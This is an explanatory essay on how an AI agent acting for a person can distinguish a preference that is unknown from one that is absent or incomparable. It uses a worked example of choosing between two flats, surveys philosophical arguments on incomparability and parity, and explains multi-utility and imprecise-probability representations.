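# Telling incomparability apart from uncertainty about a principal's preferences

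## What is the difference between having no preference and having an unknown one?

People increasingly let AI agents choose for them. An agent may book a flight, schedule a meeting or shortlist flats, often without checking back. Economists call the person someone else acts for the *principal*, and they usually worry that whoever acts has aims of their own. An AI agent can fail its principal even without such aims, because it does not know what the principal wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but had not thought to rule out.

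In that case the preference existed, but the system did not know it. Sometimes a person has no preference, even after learning everything relevant about two options and thinking them over, and does not regard them as equally good either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses the classic case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that exact forecasts of what the student would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare would not have made the choice any easier. If so, a system could not find the student's preference by searching his letters, however thoroughly, because he had none.

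### What a comparison can return

In philosophy and economics, a *preference* is a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). This differs from wanting a thing and from the impersonal claim that one thing is better. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. On that definition nobody could choose without a preference, so the student would have acquired one the moment he packed a bag. The same entry says that economists have largely not followed Samuelson this far. Distinguishing an unknown preference from an absent one requires the ordinary notion, on which a person can pick something without preferring it.

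Someone comparing two options, A and B, may prefer A (written A ≻ B), prefer B (B ≻ A), or be *indifferent* (A ∼ B). Indifference means that the two are equally good to that person, so any small bonus to one decides the choice. For example, someone who is indifferent between two identical train seats will take the one that comes with a free coffee. The fourth possibility is that none of these three relations holds.

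Preferences are *complete* when the fourth result never occurs, meaning that for every two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Much of decision theory assumes completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of modern utility theory, assumed it too, though *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" that the idealisation was appropriate.

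The assumption survives partly because it is mathematically convenient. A *utility function* gives each option a number, so that preferred options get larger numbers and options between which the person is indifferent get the same number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a single utility function can represent only complete preferences and cannot record the fourth result. The preferences must also be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. A modeller who fits one utility function to a person has therefore ruled out the fourth result before looking at any evidence. The way the evidence is collected often rules it out too. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini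 and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the people judging usually have no way to reply that they cannot compare the two.

The usual name for the fourth result, "incomplete preferences", can refer to either having no preference or having an unknown one. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) describes both uses. In economic models, the phrase means that a rational person is undecided between alternatives. In computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting, it usually means that the data include only part of a voter's true preferences.

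*Ignorance* here means that the system does not know a preference the principal has. A *gap* means that the principal neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, and that no missing fact would settle the matter. Philosophers mostly discuss gaps as incommensurability, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* uses when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that such options can still be comparable, by a further relation she calls parity.

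### Two flats and three Mayas

Suppose a software assistant must choose a flat for Maya, who cares about affordability and living near her mother. Each flat is scored out of ten on both, and higher is better. Flat A scores 8 on affordability and 3 on nearness, while Flat B scores 3 on affordability and 8 on nearness.

Let *w* be the weight Maya puts on cost, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on nearness. Flat A is then worth 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and Flat B is worth 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*. The two tie when *w* is 0.5, A is worth more when *w* is higher, and B is worth more when *w* is lower.

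| Weight on cost | Worth of flat A | Worth of flat B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | prefers B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | indifferent |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | prefers A |

The assistant has worked out from Maya's messages and past choices that *w* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but it cannot narrow the range further. Those messages and choices are consistent with at least three different accounts of her preferences.

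**Settled Maya** has already decided that cost matters a little more to her. Her weight is 0.6, so she prefers flat A by a full point. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 reflects only the assistant's ignorance, and it would shrink to a point if the assistant knew her weight. AI safety researchers have a standard model of this kind of ignorance, called the *assistance game*. As Benavoli and colleagues describe it, a human and a robot share one utility function, which only the human knows and the robot must learn. The model therefore assumes that every principal has a utility function to be learned.

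Asking the settled Maya what she prefers may be less simple than it sounds, because people can be bad at conveying their preferences. Ellis and Huang had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. An agent that saw only the choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices on average. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%, and two observed choices were enough to match that. Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the full set of choices, so useful instructions were possible, but people struggled to write them. One limit is that the experiment scored the agents against whatever people later chose. If a participant had no preference between two lotteries and simply picked one, an agent that predicted the other would be counted as missing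 a preference.

**Unsure Maya** has not settled on a weight because she is missing a fact. Her mother is recovering from an operation, and Maya does not know whether she will need to visit every other day or once a month. She will put 0.4 on cost and want flat B if the recovery goes badly, and 0.6 on cost and want flat A if it goes well. She could also be unsure because she has all the information but has not yet thought it through. Both cases are examples of *the principal's own uncertainty*. An assistant that could read her mind would not find the answer there, although the surgeon might know how the recovery will go.

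**Maya with a gap** has spoken to the surgeon, knows the rents and the bus times, and has thought about the choice for two weeks. She finds every weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, and has no further view that would single one out. Flat A comes out better under some of these weights and flat B under others, so she prefers neither.

If Maya has a gap, she is not indifferent, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone whose weight on cost was exactly 0.5 would be indifferent, and a small rent cut that raised flat A's cost score from 8 to 8.2 would make her prefer A, which would then be worth 5.6 against flat B's 5.5. Maya with a gap also accepts a weight of 0.4, at which A is worth 5.08 even after the rent cut and B is worth 6, so the cut doesn't settle her choice. Philosophers test for gaps by checking whether a small improvement to one option leaves the choice unsettled (the small-improvement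 test).

Her gap concerns this pair of flats, and she can still weigh money against family in other choices. If a flat C scored 9 on cost and 5 on nearness, it would be worth between 6.6 and 7.4 across her whole range of weights. Neither A nor B is ever worth more than 6, so she would prefer C to both. Wang makes the general point that incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives. This draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Wang's own example is a choice of holiday in which Lisbon is cheaper and Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings. Wang finds it permissible to lean a little towards either consideration. The choice would not have been hard if only one weighting had been permissible, or if all the permissible ones had favoured the same city.

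An assistant that treats every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally likely and takes the average would value both flats at 5.5. It would then report a tie, as if Maya were indifferent, and that report would be wrong about all three women.

The difference matters because an assistant has to decide whether to ask, look something up, or act. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models make a decision of this kind. In some of its tasks, including choices of apartment, the stated preferences left out one comparison. The model was supposed to act if the same option won whichever way that comparison went, and to ask otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response in about 93% of all tasks, and in 303 of its 321 failures it should have acted. Every missing comparison in these tasks stood for one of two rankings, so a question always had an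 answer, as it does with settled Maya. Unsure Maya cannot answer yet, and Maya with a gap may answer "either" or name a flat at random, which the assistant might then record as her preference.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

Settled Maya prefers flat A. She knows this and the assistant does not, so only the assistant is uncertain. Unsure Maya does not herself know which flat she will want, and an assistant with a perfect record of her state of mind would not know either.

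If Maya has a gap in her preferences, she prefers neither flat. She may be quite sure of this, and an assistant that had learned it would know everything about her preference between them. Wang imagines the same situation among experts in ethics, who could agree on their values with full certainty and also agree that no single set of precise weights is correct.

Cailloux and Destercke describe the contrast as one between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence, and they show that it changes what a system may infer. Suppose Maya is considering three flats, and the assistant learns that she prefers neither of the others to flat A. If she ranks all three without ties, she prefers A to both of the others. If her preferences may have gaps, the assistant can't infer this, and there may be another flat to which she also prefers nothing on the list.

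Watching Maya choose will not tell the cases apart either. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by deliberating. Similarly, any of the three Mayas might sign the lease on flat A if the agent needed an answer by noon.

A person can have imprecise weights while an assistant is also uncertain about what they are. Suppose Maya accepts only the weights from 0.52 to 0.6. She has no single weight, but she still prefers flat A because A wins throughout that range. An assistant that knew only "between 0.4 and 0.6" would not know she had this preference. A range of weights, or more generally a set of utility functions, can describe what a system does not know or what a person has left open, and you can't tell which from the numbers alone.

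The Maya who is unsure of her preference and the Maya who has a gap in hers are the hardest to tell apart, since neither has a ranking today. They differ in what would happen if they had every fact and enough time to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences sorts incomplete preferences by this standard. Some can be completed in exactly one way, and the most natural case is a person who hasn't discovered their complete ranking because they lack knowledge or reflection. Others can be completed in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Some cannot be completed at all, and the entry's suggested example is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

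Even a later preference does not show whether someone previously had no preference or an unknown one. Wang agrees with Chang that people can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. If Maya has a gap in her preferences, she might resolve to be the daughter who lives round the corner, and from then on give cost a weight of 0.4 and prefer flat B. If she is instead unsure of her preference, she might prefer flat B by the same date because the surgeon rang with bad news. Only in the second case has she learned something that already bore on her choice, since in the first she made up her mind when nothing obliged her to go either way. This account assumes that gaps exist, which some philosophers deny. They hold that the options always have a definite order and that Maya, after her fortnight of thought, has simply failed to see it.

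## Could every apparent gap be ignorance?

The best-known argument that gaps are real turns on small improvements. Ronald de Sousa published it in 1974 as an objection to the assumption of complete preferences, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to value. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument and asks which of two things is better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, reject its conclusion but give a clear version for preferences. If A+ is flat A after a modest rent cut, the argument has three premises:

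1. Maya does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.

If she were indifferent between A and B, any option she preferred to A would also have to be one she preferred to B. She prefers A+ to A, so she would have to prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. She is therefore not indifferent, and since premise 1 rules out a preference either way, only a gap remains.

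Suppose Maya has a gap and accepts every weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6. We can use the flats to calculate how large an improvement can be without settling her choice. If flat A has a cost score of *c* and the weight on cost is *w*, A is worth *cw* + 3(1 − *w*). This equals B's value of 8 − 5*w* when *w* = 5/(*c* + 2).

| Flat A's cost score | A's worth at weight 0.4 (B is worth 6) | A's worth at weight 0.6 (B is worth 5) | Result |
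|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | prefers B |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | gap |
| 8.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | gap |
| 10 | 5.8 | 7.2 | gap |
| 10.5 | 6 | 7.5 | no acceptable weight favours B |

Raising A's cost score from 8 to 8.5 lowers the weight on cost at which the flats tie from 0.5 to about 0.48, and Maya accepts weights both above and below 0.48. B stays ahead under at least one acceptable weight until A's score reaches 10.5, but the maximum score is 10. So even if flat A were free, she could still reasonably choose B to be near her mother.

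### What the test rules out

Someone who knew she was indifferent would take A+ at once, so continued hesitation is good evidence that she isn't knowingly indifferent. It doesn't show that she has no preference, because ignorance can cause the same hesitation. Similarly, dropping a coin into one of two sealed boxes won't help you guess which is heavier, but either one box is heavier or they weigh the same.

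Maya could be in a similar position. Suppose her weight on cost is really 0.45, but she can't tell it apart from other weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Flat B is then worth 5.75 to her and flat A 5.25, so she prefers B. After the rent cut, A+ is worth about 5.48, so she still prefers B. She hesitates both times, just as she would if she had a gap. Her hidden weight could also be 0.5, in which case she was indifferent before the cut and now prefers A+ without realising it.

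Premise 3 therefore has to mean that Maya has no preference for A+ over B. If it means only that she can't find one, the argument fails. Dorr and colleagues think the argument goes wrong here, and that people mistake not knowing of a preference for not having one.

Larger improvements make this reply harder to defend. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions of the argument with huge improvements and describes them as seemingly more promising. The flats example suggests one reason. If Maya's hidden weight is 0.45 and flat A's cost score drops to 6.4, A is worth about 1.2 points less to her than B. If Maya instead has a gap, she still has no preference, because A wins narrowly at a weight of 0.6. If she is merely ignorant of her weight and still hesitates, she must be missing a preference larger than the one-point preference for flat A that settled Maya knows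 she has. That is possible, but it is harder to believe than missing a slight preference.

### Can anyone be sure of having no preference?

Chang first answers this doubt for matters of taste. Suppose you taste coffee and jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. Chang argues that you have authority over what tastes better to you, so a sceptic would have to claim that you could never know this, even with both cups in front of you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade by the time you taste the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang responded by replacing the drinks with two dresses that you can see side by side.

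In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) extends the point to a more serious choice, between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. You might judge that neither is less painful and that they are not equally painful either. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make such judgements.

Maya's authority over her preference between two flats is less secure than her authority over a taste, because the preference depends on bus journeys and visits she has not yet experienced and may imagine badly. Chang accepts that a sceptic could concede the point about coffee and tea but not about careers. For those cases, *The Possibility of Parity* describes a hiring committee deciding which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing. The members read everything closely, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither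 has shown more talent. In Chang's view, they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and anyone who thinks there is a hidden ranking must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

One possible explanation is that people treat a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find. That is reasonable only when the search would probably have found something if it were there. Two weeks of thought would probably reveal a strong preference between the flats, but might well miss one worth a twentieth of a point. If Maya finds no preference after careful reflection, that is therefore better evidence that she has no strong preference than that she has none at all.

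*Hard Choices* also argues that choosers need only "practical certainty", not knowledge, and that how confident you must be depends on how much is at stake. You may be confident enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to leave without checking, but you would need to be much more confident that you had not left a baby in a parked car. You can also be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. That certainty is a good reason for Maya to stop searching for a preference, but it doesn't make the premise true, since you can be practically certain that the lights are off when they are on.

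In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) suggests asking whether the choice would still be difficult if we knew everything relevant, including what matters and how much. This question identifies the unsure Maya, whose difficulty the surgeon could end. It is less useful once Maya has every ordinary fact, because those who believe in a hidden ranking will say that perfect knowledge would include the one correct weight and so make the choice easy, while their opponents will say that no such weight exists.

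### A ranking that nobody can see

*Epistemicism* about hard choices is the view that one ranking of the options is always true, but the chooser can't tell which. Its strongest form borrows from Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness. He has argued that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, although nobody can know it. Similarly, there could be an exact rent at which flat A becomes better than flat B, and no research would ever reveal it. This would explain why some choices stay hard even when all the other facts are known, and why small improvements don't settle them. It also requires no relation beyond better, worse and equal. Wang, who rejects epistemicism, describes it as a minority position.

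The main difficulty is explaining what could make such a ranking true. If Maya's exact weight is 0.47 and not 0.48, some fact about her must make it so, even though it never shows in her thoughts or choices. If so, an assistant that says Maya has no preference is mistaken, but neither asking her nor gathering more data would correct the mistake, because according to epistemicism nobody can know the answer. This differs from ordinary ignorance, such as the assistant not knowing settled Maya's weight, because she could tell the assistant what that weight is.

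*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) defends complete rankings by appealing to ordinary language. It starts with inferences such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." This sounds valid for any pair of papers. If some papers were incomparable, the inference could have a true premise and a false conclusion.

Their other main argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose a career as a clarinettist is only just good, the same career with $10 less a year is not good, and a career in law is incomparable with both. If the law career is good, it must be better than the clarinet career with the lower salary. If it is not good, the clarinet career with the higher salary must be better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them. Believers in incomparability could reply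 that two options are never incomparable when one is good and the other is not. But a similar argument applies to the boundaries between good and very good, and between very good and extremely good, so they would have to confine incomparability to ever narrower ranges of value.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers the arguments that use this principle and maintains that incomparability is possible. The flats show where one might resist the principle. Suppose a flat counts as good for Maya if it is worth at least 5 at every weight she accepts. Flat B is good, since its lowest worth is 5. Flat A with a cost score of 7.9 is not, because it is worth 4.96 at a weight of 0.4. But at a weight of 0.6, A is worth 5.94 and beats B, so B is not better than A even though B is good and A is not. The principle holds again if a flat is "not good" only when it is worth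 less than 5 at every acceptable weight. Its appeal may come from clear cases, in which the verdict is the same at every weight.

Dorr and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to preferences and conclude that everyone has complete preferences, including irrational people. They argue that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more than coffee, and that "more" always yields a ranking. They support the first claim with examples from other languages, such as Finnish, where the natural translation of "I prefer tea to coffee" literally means "I like tea more than coffee".

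Dorr and colleagues acknowledge a surprising consequence of their argument. If preferring is liking more, then nobody could have intransitive preferences, because "more than" is transitive. Yet most theorists think that irrational people do have them. Dorr and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds their conclusion incredible should question the link between preferring and liking more. Questioning that link is reasonable, because decision theorists may use "prefer" for a state that everyday talk of liking does not capture.

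Even if the argument succeeds, there may be no definite preference for an assistant to find. Dorr and colleagues accept that comparisons are often vague, and they say their opponents claim "not at least as good" when they are entitled to claim only "not definitely at least as good". It could be true that Maya either prefers one of the flats or is indifferent, but vague which.

### Borderline comparisons

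John Broome argued in 1997 that hard comparisons are borderline cases of words like "better", just as some men are borderline cases of "bald". A common way to model this is to consider every acceptable precise meaning of the word. For the flats, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would give one such meaning. Under each weight, Maya prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, so it is true that one of the three holds. But none of them holds under every weight, so none is definitely true. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument of that name can't be used to distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability.

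One version of Chang's argument is especially open to this objection, although it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Chang assumes that one extra dollar of salary can't turn a career from worse than a very different one into better than it. A large enough rise can, so at some salary in between the career must be neither worse nor better. It can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

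This resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Chang points out that the assumption about the dollar is weaker, since it rules out only a direct jump from worse to better, but concedes that the argument may still appeal to us because of vagueness. Anyone who puts a single exact weight on cost has to accept such jumps. If that weight is 0.5, flat A is worse than B when A's cost score is 7.9 and better when it is 8.1.

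Broome went further, arguing that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle", which holds that A is better than B if B is not better than A and it is not false that A is better than B. Suppose the flats were incomparable over a range of rents with blurred edges. Near one edge, B would clearly not be better than A, but it would be unclear whether A was better than B. The principle would then make A better, so the edge would be sharp after all.

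Dorr and colleagues also believe in full comparability, but they give a counterexample to this principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of it. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier, so by the principle the statue is heavier. The same reasoning makes the statue lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Only part of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is absurd.

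Chang raises a different objection, that vagueness can't account for how hard these choices are. If it is merely vague what you should do, you may settle the matter however you like, much as you might decide where to draw the line for "tall". In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says the same about uncertainty and incomparability. In all three cases, nothing about how the options compare would make it wrong to flip a coin. But in a hard choice, Chang claims, it is never permissible to let a coin decide on the basis of how the options compare.

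Whether flipping a coin seems acceptable is a doubtful guide to whether someone faces incomparability or uncertainty. Chang compares uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes, and a coin is fine if nobody can look inside. But if Maya is waiting for news of her mother, she should call the surgeon before flipping a coin. A coin also seems acceptable in some hard choices. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for Sartre's student to do so. When a coin seems wrong, the reason may be how much is at stake.

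If Maya's preference is vague, an assistant can still learn which weights are acceptable and that this pair is a borderline case, but not which flat she definitely prefers, because she does not definitely prefer either.

### Incomparability or parity?

Raz held that some options can't be compared. The best case for this view is that each option is better in some respects and nothing determines how to weigh those respects against each other. The economist John Maynard Keynes reasoned similarly about evidence in 1921, in an example that Dorr and colleagues quote. One set of experiments is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and a third supports a broader generalisation. Keynes saw no answer to the question of which generalisation was most probable, and he denied that they were equally probable.

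If two options are incomparable, it is hard to explain how anyone could choose between them rationally. Raz answered that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. *Hard Choices* replies with a dilemma. If the want mattered all along, it should have counted when we compared the fruit, and counting it again is double counting. If it did not matter before, bringing it in changes the choice. This objection is weaker when the question is what Maya prefers. She can recognise that she has no preference and still sign for either flat because she needs somewhere to live, without claiming that a reason favoured it over the other.

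Chang also tries to show that very different things are often comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than an imaginary bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Chang imagines improving Talentlessi's work very slightly in one respect, again and again, until he is Michelangelo's equal. Chang argues that no single tiny improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, parity. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees, but admitted that this reply might not be decisive.

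*Hard Choices* explains parity as a difference that has size but no direction. The difference between two desserts favours the better one, or is zero if they are equally good. Lemon sorbet and apple pie may be roughly equally enjoyable, but in such different ways that the difference between them is not zero and still favours neither. This helps explain why adding whipped cream to the pie may not settle the choice.

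The incomparability and parity views differ on what happens at the edge of Maya's gap. With a cost score of 6.3, flat A ranks below flat B at every weight she accepts. With a score of 6.4, it ranks above B at a weight of 0.6, and the gap begins. On the incomparability view, that tenth of a point makes two comparable flats incomparable. On the parity view, the flats remain comparable, but A goes from being worse than B to being on a par with it. Defenders of either view still have to explain why the line falls there, or what it means for the line to be blurred, which is awkward for anyone who rejected epistemicism because of its invisible sharp boundaries.

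On either view, Maya has no hidden ranking for an assistant to find. The assistant could still discover this, and that flat C, which has higher scores, beats both of the others. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project led by Chang to build systems that would flag such cases for people to decide.

### More than one permissible preference

Hájek and Rabinowicz explain hard cases without a hidden ranking or a fourth relation. In Rabinowicz's version, as Dorr and colleagues describe it, one thing is better than another when you are required to prefer it, and two things are equally good when you are required to be indifferent. In hard cases, you are not required to prefer either option or to be indifferent. A small improvement to the other flat often leaves the case hard, because someone may still permissibly give nearness enough weight to prefer flat B. Wang's proposal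 for an AI system that could recognise hard choices builds on the same idea.

Dorr and colleagues point out that the account conflicts with the ordinary logic of "better". The last row of the table can illustrate this if the scale runs past ten. With a cost score of 10.5, flat A ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and wins at every other acceptable weight. Everyone must therefore prefer A or be indifferent, which makes A at least as good as B. B is not at least as good as A, because people may prefer A. Together these would normally make A better than B, but on Rabinowicz's account they don't, because nobody is required to prefer A. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this, while Dorr and colleagues take it as a reason to reject the account.

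An assistant may have the most to discover under this account. A reasonable person may prefer either flat A or flat B, and a particular person may well prefer one of them. The assistant can learn which one its principal prefers, or that she prefers neither.

### What is better and what Maya prefers

The accounts of Raz, Broome, Chang and Rabinowicz are mainly about value. Whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo is a question about the two artists, and it may have an answer even if nobody prefers one to the other. But an assistant acting for Maya needs to know which flat she prefers, which is a fact about her. She can prefer one flat even if neither is better, just as someone can prefer jazz to opera without thinking jazz is the greater art.

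Suppose epistemicism about value is true and flat B would be slightly better for her. She could still have no preference between the flats. If someone could tell her that B was better, and she would then prefer it, she is unsure of her preference in the same way as when she is waiting for the surgeon's call. But epistemicists think nobody can know the ranking in cases like this, so nobody could tell her. Even if she believed a reliable adviser who said that B was slightly better for her, her own priorities might favour neither flat.

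Showing that value is always complete would therefore not show that preferences are. For that, Dorr and colleagues need their separate argument about liking, which depends on treating "prefers" as another way of saying "likes more". Maya also knows more about her preferences than about what is good for her. A doctor or an accountant might correct her about which flat would be better for her. To correct her claim that she has no preference, they would need evidence of a weight she had failed to notice, such as a tendency to choose the same way whenever money and family conflict.

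## Why can the same set of utility functions describe both?

A single utility function gives each option one number, so it cannot represent a gap. Economists use several functions at once instead. For Maya with a gap, each weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a different utility function, and she prefers one flat to another only if all of these functions rank it higher. An assistant trying to work out settled Maya's weight may write down exactly the same functions, but as candidates for the one that is really hers.

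### Preference by unanimity

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume complete preferences. As Cailloux and Destercke explain, his utility functions give x a larger number than y if a person prefers x to y, but a larger number need not mean a preference. For Maya with a gap, the function with a weight of 0.5 on cost is one such function. It puts flat C above A and B, as she does. But after a small rent cut it also puts A above B, although she does not prefer A to B.

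Using a whole set of functions removes this fault. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the standard result, which they credit to Shapley and Baucells and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The person's preferences must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. They must also be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities can't cause sudden jumps, and independent, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions leaves the preference between them unchanged. If and only if all this holds, there is a convex set *U* of utility functions (one that contains every average of its members) such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*:

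*p* ≽ *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in *U*.

Here *p* ≽ *q* means *p* is at least as good as *q* for this person, and each sum is a lottery's expected utility. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. The preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough.

The flats show why several utility functions are needed when there are gaps. Moving from B to A gains five points on cost and loses five on nearness. With a cost weight of 0.4, the gain is worth 2 and the loss 3, and with a weight of 0.6, the gain is worth 3 and the loss 2. Moving from B to C gains six points on cost and loses only three on nearness, so it is an improvement at both weights. With one utility function, every change is an improvement, a loss or a tie, so there are no gaps. Adding a function to the set can remove changes from the list of agreed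 improvements but never adds any. Maya has a gap between two flats when moving from one to the other is neither an agreed improvement, nor an agreed loss, nor a tie under every function.

Maya's preferences do not determine exactly which functions are in her set. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 alone give the same unanimous verdicts as the whole range between them, because each flat's worth changes linearly with the weight. In a note correcting *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but true in some cases, including when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Maya's preferences meet this condition because those two weights are enough to define them.

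A set can also be very large, such as all the utility functions that rank outcomes in a given order. Suppose a traveller most wants to arrive on time, would accept arriving an hour late, and least wants to miss a connection. One airline offers these outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a second with 60%, 30% and 10%, and a third with 70%, 0% and 30%. The second airline beats the first under every utility function that ranks the outcomes in the traveller's order. Whether it beats the third depends on how bad a missed connection is. Cailloux and Destercke use these probabilities to illustrate *stochastic dominance*, which holds when all such functions agree.

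### The same functions as candidates

The airline example leaves open why the traveller's utilities are missing. She may have no view on how much worse a missed connection is than an hour's delay, or she may have an exact view that nobody has asked about. Danan and colleagues give both as reasons to study incomplete preferences, since people may be intrinsically indecisive or may have complete preferences that researchers can only partly identify. The same theorem covers both cases.

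The meaning of ≽ differs between the two cases. For Maya with a gap, "C ≽ A" means that she likes C at least as much as A. For an assistant that doesn't know settled Maya's weight, it means that the assistant can be sure she does. If neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, Maya with a gap doesn't rank A and B, whereas settled Maya does, but the assistant has too little information to tell how.

A set of utility functions can even describe several people. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the rankings on which a family of complete preferences all agree, and mentions decision makers made up of several agents, each with their own utility function. Suppose Maya were choosing with a partner, and her weight on cost were 0.6 and the partner's 0.4. The couple would have no joint preference between A and B, even though each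 of them had complete preferences and the assistant might know both weights exactly.

### Sets of probabilities

The same ambiguity arises with beliefs. Unsure Maya will put 0.6 on cost if her mother recovers well and 0.4 if she doesn't. If the probability of a good recovery is *p*, flat A has an expected worth of 5 + *p* and flat B of 6 − *p*, so A is the better bet when *p* is above 0.5. But Maya may not have an exact probability in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes George Boole, who denied in 1854 that the strength of an expectation, considered as an emotion, could be measured on a numerical scale.

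A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. If Maya's credal set contains every value of *p* from 0.4 to 0.7, A ranks higher at one end of that range and B at the other, so the flats are again unranked.

The statistician Peter Walley based such sets on the prices at which someone would trade a bet. Maya might pay up to £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if her mother recovers well, and refuse to sell it for less than £70. At £55 she would neither buy nor sell. According to Cailloux and Destercke, Walley took the set to model a person's belief, without assuming an exact distribution behind it. The philosopher Isaac Levi also argued for sets of probabilities, as part of a logical interpretation of probability. Robust Bayesians may use the same set, but they assume that one distribution in it is correct and that they don't know which.

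In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) prove a formal connection between sets of probabilities and incomplete preferences. They extend the theory of "desirable gambles" from imprecise probability to gambles with several components, and show that the extended theory is equivalent to a traditional theory of incomplete preferences. Results from either field therefore carry over to the other, as does the question of whether a set describes incomparability or uncertainty.

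*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Someone indecisive only in beliefs has several probability distributions and one utility function, while someone indecisive only in tastes has one distribution and several utility functions. Either can leave flats A and B unranked, but other comparisons can tell the two apart. If Maya knew that her mother would recover well, unsure Maya would choose A, while Maya with a gap would still have no preference. Now suppose we offer her a choice between two bets, one paying £100 if her mother recovers well and the other paying £100 if a coin lands heads. Unsure Maya can't rank the bets if her probabilities for a good recovery range from 0.4 to 0.7, but Maya with a gap can if her single probability is 0.6. A person can also be indecisive in both ways, and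 *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) characterises such preferences.

These comparisons show what Maya is undecided about only if she answers them herself. An assistant might also use several distributions because it doesn't know her exact belief, or several utility functions because it doesn't know her exact taste.

### Ontic and epistemic readings

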